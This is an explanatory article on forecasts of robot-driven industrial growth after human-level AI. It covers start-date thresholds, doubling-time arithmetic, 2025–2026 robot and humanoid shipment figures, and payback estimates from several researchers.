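# Forecasts of when robot-driven industrial growth could begin and how fast it would run

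## The three quantities being forecast

An industrial explosion is physical growth that accelerates as automated factories and robots produce more automated factories and robots. The phrase adapts "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965 for the runaway improvement that would follow once machines could design better machines than people can. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note written for Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, extends the idea from software to mines, power stations and assembly lines. Nobody has built an industrial system that can copy itself without human workers, so every figure for when this growth could begin or how fast it would run is a forecast.

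### Why workers limit growth today

The number of workers today limits how many factories are worth building. A country that doubles its factories without doubling its workforce ends up with idle machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses this limit to explain why modern economies reinvest so little. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and his calculations recur throughout the literature on this question.

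If machines under AI control can dig ore, smelt it, pour concrete, and assemble and repair equipment, one year's output can include the next year's factories and the robots to run them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that, leaving aside scarce natural resources, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Each year's addition is therefore a fixed fraction of what already exists, and growth compounds. New inventions would speed up this growth, but it doesn't depend on them. Using growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research.

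Davidson and Hadshar expect machines spread over many factories to reproduce collectively, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for others. No single robot has to build a copy of itself. Only construction, machining, assembly and the supply of materials and energy have to run without people, so most of the service economy can stay as it is. Binder says that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast a robot-driven economy could grow.

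He also argues that the loop would continue even if robots couldn't do a few of the tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is a bigger assumption for specialist toolmaking than for loading trucks.

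Someone also has to pay for the new machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates technological self-replication, where machines can make machines, from financial self-sustenance, where the income from the machines yields enough saving to maintain and extend the automation. Even with capable robots, growth could be slow if their owners spend the proceeds instead of reinvesting them. In Binder's figures, output doubles roughly every year if the economy reinvests everything, and every 20 months if it reinvests half.

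### Start date, delay and growth rate

Forecasts of robot-driven industrial growth concern three quantities. The first is the start date, for which forecasters use different thresholds. The second is the delay between human-level AI and the full automation of manufacturing, including construction, mining and power. Human-level AI, often called AGI, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. The third is the growth rate of output, or of the number of robots, in the first years after this growth begins.

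Two of the quantities fit together by addition:

start date = date of human-level AI + delay

The growth rate is not part of the sum that gives the start date. Two people might agree that an automated economy would double every year and that automation would take five years after human-level AI. If one expects human-level AI in 2030 and the other in 2050, their start dates are 2035 and 2055. A forecast of very fast growth can therefore come with a very late start date, which is easy to miss when a headline reports only the doubling time.

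Nearly all the published growth rates are conditional in this way. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder assumes full automation and asks what follows. He concedes that the usual economic forecast of slow growth may be right, because it amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen, which he regards as a question about technology. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. They place the resulting surge in demand at the end of 2027 "to make the timing concrete". Because they assume that date, their 2030 production figures are not a prediction for 2030.

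The person who shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same complaint more bluntly, writing that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems mostly fair, but in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* Binder addresses part of the missing question by asking whether people who had human-level AI would know which machines to build in place of workers. He also treats the date of human-level AI as a much larger source of uncertainty than the time it would take to spread through the economy. He writes that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption is "a rounding error" compared with that gap.

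### Why physical work would follow cognitive work

The delay exists because most forecasters expect machines to master desk work before manual work. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the most important cognitive tasks, above all AI research, cover a narrower range than physical tasks and leave better records. Documents, meeting notes and screen recordings show how office work is done, while data on handling objects is expensive to collect. Purely virtual tasks also avoid the difficulties of working with real places and materials.

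Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the writing of AI software first, chip design next, and chip production last. AI companies can observe their own programmers and generate the training data themselves. Chip designers pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, mostly outside those companies. Chip production involves physical tasks, from mining to running the plants, and robotics has improved more slowly than other areas of AI.

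Hardware adds further delay because factories would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even from a perfect design, whereas a company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system once it is trained. Training a leading AI system takes about three months, while building a chip plant takes years. Davidson and Hadshar also compare rates of improvement. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, compared with a guess of one to four years for robots. They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first.

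Binder expects a short gap. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job has already mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation demand them. He thinks it would need only a body. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them. Machines can therefore already do skilled work under competent control, which he thinks robots have lacked.

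These positions conflict less than they appear to because the forecasters start counting from different milestones. Davidson and Hadshar count from when AI begins to speed up AI research, which might come well before AI can do every remote job. Binder counts from when AI can do every remote job, and by then much of the robotics problem would be solved almost by definition. A stricter definition of human-level AI makes its date later and the delay that follows shorter, so it is not safe to add one forecaster's delay to another's date for human-level AI.

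The delay between automating cognitive work and automating physical work could conceivably last decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model in which machines take over a type of work once there is enough computing power for it. In its illustrative calibration, the world's AI computing power grows about 22% a year. Cognitive work becomes fully automated after about 11.5 years, and physical work roughly 80 years later, after about 92.

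That number comes almost entirely from two inputs. The two dates imply that physical work needs ten million times as much computation as cognitive work, and computing power growing 22% a year takes 11.5 years to increase tenfold. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has recently doubled about every 12 months. If computing power grew at that pace, the ten-million-fold gap would close in about 23 years. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the example is best read as showing how sensitive the delay is to these inputs.

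Physical output may also rise before the robots arrive. Davidson and Hadshar describe a phase in which AI directs human manual workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and advising each worker in real time. They multiply a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs to get roughly ten times today's physical output. They acknowledge that the estimate is loose. This one-time gain would end when people are working as well as they can, and it would make the start of robot-driven growth harder to spot in the output figures.

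### Turning a growth rate into a doubling time

Forecasters quote the speed of growth either as a continuous rate per year or as a doubling time. If a quantity starts at $Y_0$ and grows at a continuous rate $g$, then after $t$ years it has reached

$$Y(t) = Y_0 e^{gt}$$

and it has doubled when $e^{gt} = 2$, which gives a doubling time of $\ln 2 / g$, or 0.693 divided by $g$. A rate of 0.8 a year means 0.693 / 0.8 = 0.87 years, a little over ten months.

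A continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year multiplies a quantity by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, in twelve months, because growth during the year itself compounds. That is an increase of more than 120%, not 80%. At ordinary growth rates the difference hardly matters.

| Continuous rate (per year) | Multiple after 1 year | Multiple after 3 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 69 years |
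| 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 23 years |
| 0.26 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 11 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 4.1 | 67 | 6 months |

The top two rows describe familiar economies. Speakers in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) put world growth at under 1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 3% after it. Economists often use "explosive growth" to mean another jump of about that proportion. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. That would raise 3% to 30% a year, the third row. At that rate, output takes more than two and a half years to double. Estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year therefore imply much faster growth than economists often mean by "explosive."

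The formula assumes a steady growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the rate to rise, because experience makes robots cheaper to build, and the growth rate doubles when robots become twice as easy to make. They guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If that takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes one year, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take eighteen months.

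### Output, robots, electricity and GDP

Even a correct doubling time is of little use unless the reader knows what is doubling, because parts of the same economy can grow at very different rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder starts from today's American economy, assumes full automation, and calculates how fast each industry could then expand. Production of machinery and primary metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities, a large sector that needs a lot of capital to expand, take a little over four years to double at today's operating hours. The robot population grows from near zero to tens of millions in the first few years. Utilities grow at an average rate of about 0.16 a year during their first doubling, less than a third of the 0.53 that Binder calculates as the economy's maximum.

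Robot numbers are the easiest to misread because they start so low. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production has been doubling every six months. They doubt this trend is reliable, but three more years of it would bring production to about a million a year. Billions of people do physical work, so even that would have only a slight effect on total output. Davidson and Hadshar likewise argue that robot doubling times begin to describe industry as a whole only once robots do much of its labour.

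GDP can mislead in the other direction, because it adds up goods at their prices and an industrial explosion would change those prices. If factories made ten times as many machines and sold each for a tenth of today's price, spending on machines would not change. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but the corrections become unreliable when the mix of goods changes this quickly. For this reason, Binder declines to convert his results into GDP. He counts physical output instead, which he also considers a better guide to military power and material abundance. So an economist who forecasts 30% GDP growth and an engineer who forecasts a yearly doubling of machinery might be describing the same future, or quite different ones.

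There is less evidence on the delay than on the other two quantities, and most of it comes from expert surveys, crowd forecasts and scenarios that give dates. Factory accounts, robot prices and national input-output tables (records of what each industry buys from every other) are mostly used to estimate the growth rate, and models of the changeover extend them to the first few years. Wartime production surges and current supply chains indicate how quickly manufacturers can raise output from a small base. Growth theory is used to study whether the loop would keep accelerating.

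## What would count as the start, and what factory data show now

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to replace those workers in fully autonomous factories, and then nanotechnology, meaning machines that build at a very small scale. Robot-driven growth starts somewhere in the shift from workers to robots. Factories would make that shift a few tasks at a time, so the start date would depend on the threshold chosen, and two reasonable thresholds could give dates several years apart.

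### Five possible thresholds

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the main count of robots. Its 2025 totals came out in September 2026 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Central banks, statistics offices and energy agencies publish most of the other useful figures. Two of the thresholds seem to have no regular publisher.

| Threshold | What to measure | Who publishes it | Reporting delay | What could imitate it |
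|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots double within a set time | Robots in operation | IFR, yearly | About 9 months after the year ends | Subsidies, purchases for display |
| Robots do most of the work of making robots | Human hours per robot, including its parts | No regular publisher; some companies give staff numbers | Irregular | Buying parts that people make elsewhere |
| An autonomous sector could survive without human inputs | Human labour in everything the sector buys | No regular publisher; national input-output tables would help | A year or more | Hidden remote operators and repair crews |
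| Electricity output doubles | Power generated | Energy agencies, monthly | Weeks to 2 months, after years of growth | Data centres, ordinary industrialisation |
| Output shifts lastingly from consumer goods to machinery and metals | Industrial production by type of product | Central banks and statistics offices, monthly | Weeks | Rearmament, investment booms |

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the explosion by robot doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots and other machines doing physical work to double. The hard part is deciding which machines to count. Manufacturers make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so a simple count would mainly track household cleaning. Industrial robots are a better guide. IFR counted 5 million of them in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the stock would double in about eight years.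 For it to double in two years, factories would have to add about 2.1 million robots in the first year, on top of replacing worn-out ones, but they installed just over 600,000 in 2025.

Robots already help to make robots, as Denain and Rivière point out, so the threshold for the start has to be the share of the work that robots do. That share has to include work in the supply chain. Otherwise, a company that fully automated its final assembly line would seem from its own staff figures to have made a breakthrough, even if people at other firms still ground the gears and wound the motors.

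An autonomous sector that could survive without human inputs is the strictest of the five, and close to what the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. It is also the hardest to observe. The sector might keep buying from people because they were cheap, even if it no longer needed them. It might also look independent while still needing people in a few places, until something broke. Without cutting the sector off from people, an observer could only estimate how much human labour went into its purchases.

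Electricity generation is harder to overstate because power stations meter it, and some models of the changeover use it as a stand-in for output. But it would be slow to confirm a start, since even Binder's automated economy needs over four years to double its utilities at today's operating hours. A doubling alone also wouldn't show that robots were driving growth, since China doubled its electricity output in about six years in the early 2000s with an ordinary human workforce.

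A shift from consumer goods to machinery and metals would show up sooner. An economy that reinvests most of its output makes machines and steel instead of clothes and kitchens, and machinery and steel grow fastest in Binder's calculation. Governments can also force such a shift. During the Second World War, American tank production grew more than fourfold a year, but Denain and Rivière note that wartime output fell sharply once the orders stopped. A shift would therefore have to last to count as the start, and observers would have to wait to see whether it did.

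The phase in which AI directs human workers complicates three of these thresholds. If that phase raised physical output tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar loosely estimate, electricity use could double and machinery production could boom with hardly any new robots. Some of the extra machinery could even be conventional robots built by people.

### Robot production in 2025

Denain and Rivière compiled production figures for five kinds of robot and fitted a growth trend to the data for 2022 to 2025. The doubling times they found are easier to compare as yearly growth rates.

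| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid figure for two reasons. Output that starts from a few hundred machines can double many times and still be small, whereas an industry already making half a million units can't. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. The trend is therefore weak evidence of demand for labour. They still give it some weight because humanoid output is growing faster than that of many products at the same stage, and manufacturers have hardly begun to invest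 in automated production lines for humanoids.

They consider quadrupeds a more reliable guide. Buyers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and sell entry-level models for about $1,600.

The trend for robotic arms depends heavily on the years chosen. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, 2% below the 2022 peak, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Installations then rose 11% in 2025. From 2022 to 2025 they grew less than 3% a year, which implies a doubling time of about 25 years, while growth at the 2025 rate would double them in under seven. The eight-year figure lies between the two. IFR counts installations and Denain and Rivière estimate production, so the two series may differ. Still, the range is so wide that one good year for arms would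 be weak evidence that robot-driven industrial growth had begun.

Nearly all of the 2025 increase came from China. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots, almost 60,000 more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, IFR reports. Installations rose 12% in the United States, fell 19% in Japan and fell 8% in Germany. They rose 38% in Brazil, which IFR attributes mainly to the car industry and probably to Chinese carmakers investing there. In a small market, investment by one industry can raise installations enough to look like a take-off.

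China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 places robotics at the centre of the industrial system, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). If the number of robots doubled quickly in China alone, that could therefore reflect state policy, with people still building the robots.

Nobody in the industry is forecasting the start of robot-driven industrial growth. The International Federation of Robotics expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. The consulting firm Deloitte describes sales as flat at roughly 500,000 a year from 2021 and sees a possible turning point by 2030, when shipments might reach a million a year. Even a million new robots in one year would add less than a fifth to today's stock.

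### Humanoid sales in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ. Denain and Rivière give 16,000, while the research firm Omdia puts shipments at 13,000, 87% of them made in China, according to Newtalk's *研調：2035年人形機器人年出貨量增至260萬台* (2026). IFR counted about 7,000, but it includes only full-size machines taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out consumer and military models, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). IFR's definition does not require legs, so a wheeled machine with a human-like upper body can qualify.

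The gap between estimates widened in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted 19,100, according to 蕃新聞's *人形機器人出貨量成長三倍，但不到15%真正用於工廠生產* (2026). 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) gives the estimates from IDC and Frost & Sullivan, and its *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) gives a Chinese industry group's much higher total.

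| Who counted | Humanoids, January to June 2026 | Rise on a year earlier | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | nearly 300% | about 6 months |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% | 5 months |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | not given | |
| Chinese industry group (China only) | over 40,000 | not given | |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest, but the three firms that give a growth rate all put the doubling time at five to six months. The trend that Denain and Rivière fitted to 2025 has therefore broadly held, though there are signs of slowing. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and more than 38,000 over the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half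 to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time nearer eight months. Analysts expect it to lengthen further. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, or one doubling every 16 months.

Denain and Rivière's main objection, that buyers don't put the machines to work, has also held. In the first half of 2026, over 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 世界新聞網. The last two total about 4,000 machines. Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry research firm, puts the share going into production below 15%. Its research chief, Wang Xianbin, warns that shipments don't necessarily equal real demand, and 蕃新聞 lists sales between related companies, government display projects and dealers' stock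 among the reasons.

Growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026 again came from parks, shops and public venues. The manufacturer AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, while Counterpoint still describes use in factories and warehouses as proof of concept, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Carmakers, usually the first industrial buyers, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots, IFR secretary general Susanne Bieller told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026).

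This makes raw humanoid shipments a poor sign that growth has started. A better sign, used by Phyllis Wang, an analyst at the bank UBS, is repeat orders from industrial customers, because a company buying for publicity has little reason to reorder. Repeat orders would mean that the machines had been worth their price at least once. The orders have to come from factories to mean much, because schools and developers already reorder from one Chinese maker, Booster Robotics.

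### What humanoids do in factories, and how well

Deployed humanoids move parts between stations, stack boxes and load other machines. UBTech, a large Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 model reaches only 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The company aims for 80% by 2027. A person has to change the robot's hands when the task changes. At a trade fair in May 2026, a garment-factory robot from Aitu took ten seconds to lift a piece of cloth onto a table. Aitu's chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20% to 30% of a worker's, according to 羊城晚报's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

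Some results on single tasks look much better. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot called the G2 threads holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 for a worker, which is at best 40% more parts an hour. The same model completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a trial at an electronics manufacturer. Conventional robots have long beaten people at one fixed, repeated motion, so these results are less surprising than they look. Forecasts of an industrial explosion depend on machines that can switch between tasks, and the low figures come from more varied work.

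Reliability matters as much as speed. Xiaomi's president said that two of the company's robots finished over 90% of their assigned work during three hours on an electric-car line that produces a car every 76 seconds. If each car brings one task, a 10% failure rate means a missed task about every 13 minutes, and someone has to stand by to deal with it. Aitu reports 97% success at separating pieces of fabric, or about one failure in 33 attempts. IFR says many humanoids now in use need people to operate them remotely, so part of their output is still human labour.

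These productivity figures all come from companies that make or use the robots, not from independent tests, and they probably overstate what the robots can do. If UBTech's range is right, the roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in early 2026 would do the work of 1,200 to 2,000 people on a single shift, compared with the more than 100 million people employed in the clothing industry alone. Robots could still be worth buying at this level of productivity, since Aitu estimates that its machine would pay for itself in about 18 months at its present efficiency.

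### How much of robot-making is automated

The nearest regular statistic is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR (2026) puts the world average at 152 and South Korea, the leader, at 1,066. Density can be used to put a rough bound on the share of work that robots do, though it doesn't measure that share directly. If each robot replaced three people by running around the clock, robots would do about 4% of the combined work of robots and employees worldwide, and 24% in South Korea. To reach half, a country would need a density of about 3,300, three times South Korea's. The estimate covers all manufacturing and leaves out machine tools and other equipment that do a lot of work but don't count as robots.

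There is little direct evidence on robot assembly. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its humanoid factory, and aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes between 150 and 500, and assume that the real capacity is 60% of the target. That would be 6,000 robots from 500 people, or roughly 150 hours of human work per robot if each person works 1,800 hours a year.

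For much larger plants, Denain and Rivière use staffing ratios from battery and car factories, which give 40,000 to 120,000 workers for 10 million humanoids a year, or 7 to 22 hours of labor per robot. At RoboFab's ratio, the same output would take about 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière attribute the difference to economies of scale, which is plausible but untested, because nobody has built a humanoid factory of that size.

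None of these figures includes the human hours spent making motors, gears and sensors. If companies published total human hours per robot, including parts, a fall towards zero would be the most direct sign of a start.

### Telling a start from a boom

A rough calculation shows how soon monthly statistics could separate robot-driven growth from a strong business cycle. In the first case, machinery output doubles every year and electricity grows at a continuous rate of 0.16 a year, Binder's average for utilities. The yearly doubling is his pace for the whole of a fully automated economy, so it is cautious for machinery. In the second case, owners reinvest only half of their output. Machinery output then doubles every 20 months, Binder's figure for that case, and electricity growth slows in proportion, to a rate of about 0.10. The comparison is a very strong boom, in which machinery output is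 assumed to rise 15% a year and electricity 4%.

The test needs margins wide enough to absorb bad weather, revised data and a rush of orders. Let it require machinery output 50% above its previous peak and electricity 10% above its own. Measuring from the previous peak stops a recovery from recession from counting as growth. A quantity growing at a continuous rate $g$ passes a multiple $m$ after

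$$t = \frac{\ln m}{g}$$

years. Machinery that doubles every year has $g = 0.693$, and $\ln 1.5$ is 0.405, so it passes after 0.585 years, or seven months.

| Case | Months until machinery is up 50% | Months until electricity is up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Start, everything reinvested | 7 | 7 |
| Start, half reinvested | 12 | 12 |
| Very strong boom | 35 | 29 |

A true start would pass the test within a year, but the boom would have to run for almost three years without a pause to pass it. The US Federal Reserve publishes machinery output about two weeks after each month ends, and the US Energy Information Administration publishes power generation after about two months. With these delays, American data would show the start 9 to 14 months after growth began at these rates. That growth begins only when new factories deliver, which Denain and Rivière put at six to nine months after construction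 starts in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

A boom in data centres is the hardest case to distinguish from robot-driven growth, because it raises demand for electricity and some machinery at the same time. American statistics mostly class data centres as commercial customers, so most of their electricity use stays out of the industrial figures. Servers count as electronics, outside the machinery index. The index does include turbines and cooling equipment, so a large enough building programme would still raise it.

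Hours worked would be more informative. In an ordinary boom, factories hire people and lengthen shifts. If machinery output rose 50% while hours in the industry stayed flat, more labour could not explain the increase. The cause could be robots, but it could also be AI directing human workers, which could double output about three times before the gains ran out. Only a count of the robots at work would distinguish the two, and if growth began in January, the IFR would not publish that year's figures until September of the following year, 20 months later.

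## Estimates from robot prices and factory returns

The time an automated economy's equipment takes to produce its own value gives a quick estimate of how fast that economy could first grow. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the equipment takes about a year to do this, both for American manufacturing as a whole and for a single humanoid robot. They assume today's physical technology and cheap AI that can direct the machines as well as skilled people would.

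### What American factories earn on their equipment

For manufacturing they use figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, meaning the value of what they sold minus the materials and services they bought. They did it with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, matching the existing stock would take

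$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, because $2.6 billion would be only $200 a year for each of the about 13 million people who work in American manufacturing. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio between the two figures.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing new equipment. If labour took half of value added, only half would be left for new factories, and the doubling time would rise to just over four years. But robots should cost less than people, and factories without people could run day and night. They judge that the longer hours would more than make up for the cost of labour. They treat construction time as a small correction, since determined builders have finished large plants in under a year. They also suppose that better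 management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

The step from two years to one therefore depends almost entirely on the gain from better management. The best workers produce about twice as much as average ones, and the best firms about three times as much. They multiply these to get a factor of six, then reduce it because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the figure for workers is output per person, and the calculation needs output per dollar of equipment. A furnace doesn't melt steel twice as fast when its operator is twice as good, though it might break down less often.

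Longer hours may also help less than they seem to. In the online discussion of the note, a reader pointed out that metal and chemical plants mostly run around the clock already. The same reader gave a figure of about 100 hours a week for light manufacturing, which came from an AI model. Going from 100 hours to 168 would multiply output by at most 1.7. If robots and their computers took a quarter of value added, instead of the half that people take, the doubling time before any gain from management would be 2.1 / (0.75 × 1.7), or about 1.6 years. A twofold gain from management would cut this to ten months.

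One omission works in the other direction. Some of today's capital exists only because firms employ people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder cites management offices, driver cabs and payroll systems as examples. A factory with no staff could do without them, so it would have less capital to reproduce.

There is also a difference between a payback time and a doubling time. If new factories started work at once and their output went straight into more factories, growth would compound, and a payback time of 2.1 years would mean a doubling time of only 17 months. Real factories take time to build. Suppose that each dollar of investment yields nothing for $L$ years. The factories at work today are then the ones that owners paid for $L$ years ago, when the economy was smaller, and the steady growth rate $g$ satisfies

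$$g = \frac{e^{-gL}}{T}$$

where $T$ is the payback time. With $T$ at 2.1 years and a lag of one year, $g$ is 0.34 and the doubling time is two years. Reading the payback time as a doubling time is therefore about right if factories take a year to start producing. Replacing worn-out equipment would slow growth somewhat more.

### The tenfold gain from AI-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar also use the gaps between average and excellent performance to estimate a tenfold gain from AI-directed human workers (2 × 3 × 2, rounded down). The evidence for the three factors is uneven.

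The twofold gain from better individual work has the most evidence behind it. Two studies of how much workers' output varies imply that someone three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best worker in 700, produces 1.6 or 1.9 times the average. Pay for American labourers also varies about twofold, from $13 to $26 an hour. This evidence doesn't show that AI instruction would raise an ordinary worker to that level, and in the online discussion the authors said they were unsure that it could do so alone.

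To estimate the gain from running firms better, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers that found firms two standard deviations above the mean to be 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They stop at two standard deviations because good firms also have better equipment, which AI advice could not quickly supply. Some of the remaining gap probably also comes from equipment, so the threefold gain seems high.

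They cite no data for the last factor, the doubling of the manual workforce as office workers change jobs, and say only that it "could easily be another 2X". One reader doubted it, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide and many people who lost office jobs might prefer unemployment benefits to factory work. The same reader thought that better workers could not raise output much at plants running non-stop, which would need new equipment or products that used less material.

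The low end of each range, with no new manual workers, gives 1.5 × 1.7, or about 2.6 times today's output. The high end gives 2 × 3.7 × 2, or about 15 times. Other readers thought tenfold was too low. One argued that if a few workers are many times better than the rest, the studies understate what the average worker could gain. Another pointed to the much larger productivity gaps between countries, and the authors agreed that their estimate suits the United States better than poorer places. Still, tenfold would be hard to defend as more than a rough middle of a wide range.

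### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's second calculation assumes that humanoid robots able to do any manual job "drop from the sky tomorrow". An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much work by running day and night, and AI could double that by directing it as well as the most productive people work. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000. At that cost, a robot would pay for itself in 100/240 of a year, or five months.

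They think five months is too short, mainly because of the factories. The $100,000 includes a charge for using a factory, which its owner might spread over ten years. But to double the number of robots, owners would sooner or later have to build a second factory and pay for it within a single doubling time. If robots doubled every year, the factory charge would be ten times higher. If they doubled every two years, it would be five times higher. Suppose that the factory charge makes up a fraction $f$ of the robot's price. The robots can double in $D$ years if each one earns enough in that time to pay for a copy of itself and the copy's share of a new factory. In thousands of dollars,

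$$240\,D = 100\left(1 - f + \frac{10f}{D}\right)$$

$D$ would be just over two years if the whole price were factory charge, and about 13 months if the charge were a fifth of the price. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate the fraction, so their two years is close to the most this correction could add.

Building factories quickly also costs more. Factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean finishing new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be very expensive, and perhaps impossible without new technology, but they expect doubling in two years to add little cost. With both corrections, they lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years.

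Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the doubling time again. Part of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, such as design and planning, which AI would do almost for free. If that were half the cost, the doubling time would halve, to a year or less. The one-half share is an assumption, and they put less weight on the robot calculation than on the factory one.

They also give reasons why the first doublings might come sooner in practice. People would help build the robots, and owners could convert existing factories before building new ones. Output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Yet they estimate the first robot doubling times at "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is slower than the one year in their summary table.

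### Three versions of the payback sum

Two other published calculations use the same idea. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. They credit it with five workers' output because it works nearly all the time, then subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and wear. Binder multiplies a wage of $30 an hour by the 8,760 hours in a year and assumes the robot costs $30,000.

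| | Davidson and Hadshar | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pay | $40,000 a year | $50,000 a year | $30 an hour |
| Robot's output compared with one worker | 6 times | 5 times | about 4.4 times |
| Value of a year's work | $240,000 | $250,000 | $263,000 |
| Yearly running costs | none | $25,000 | none |
| Cost of the robot | $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Payback time | 5 months | just over 5 months | 6 weeks |

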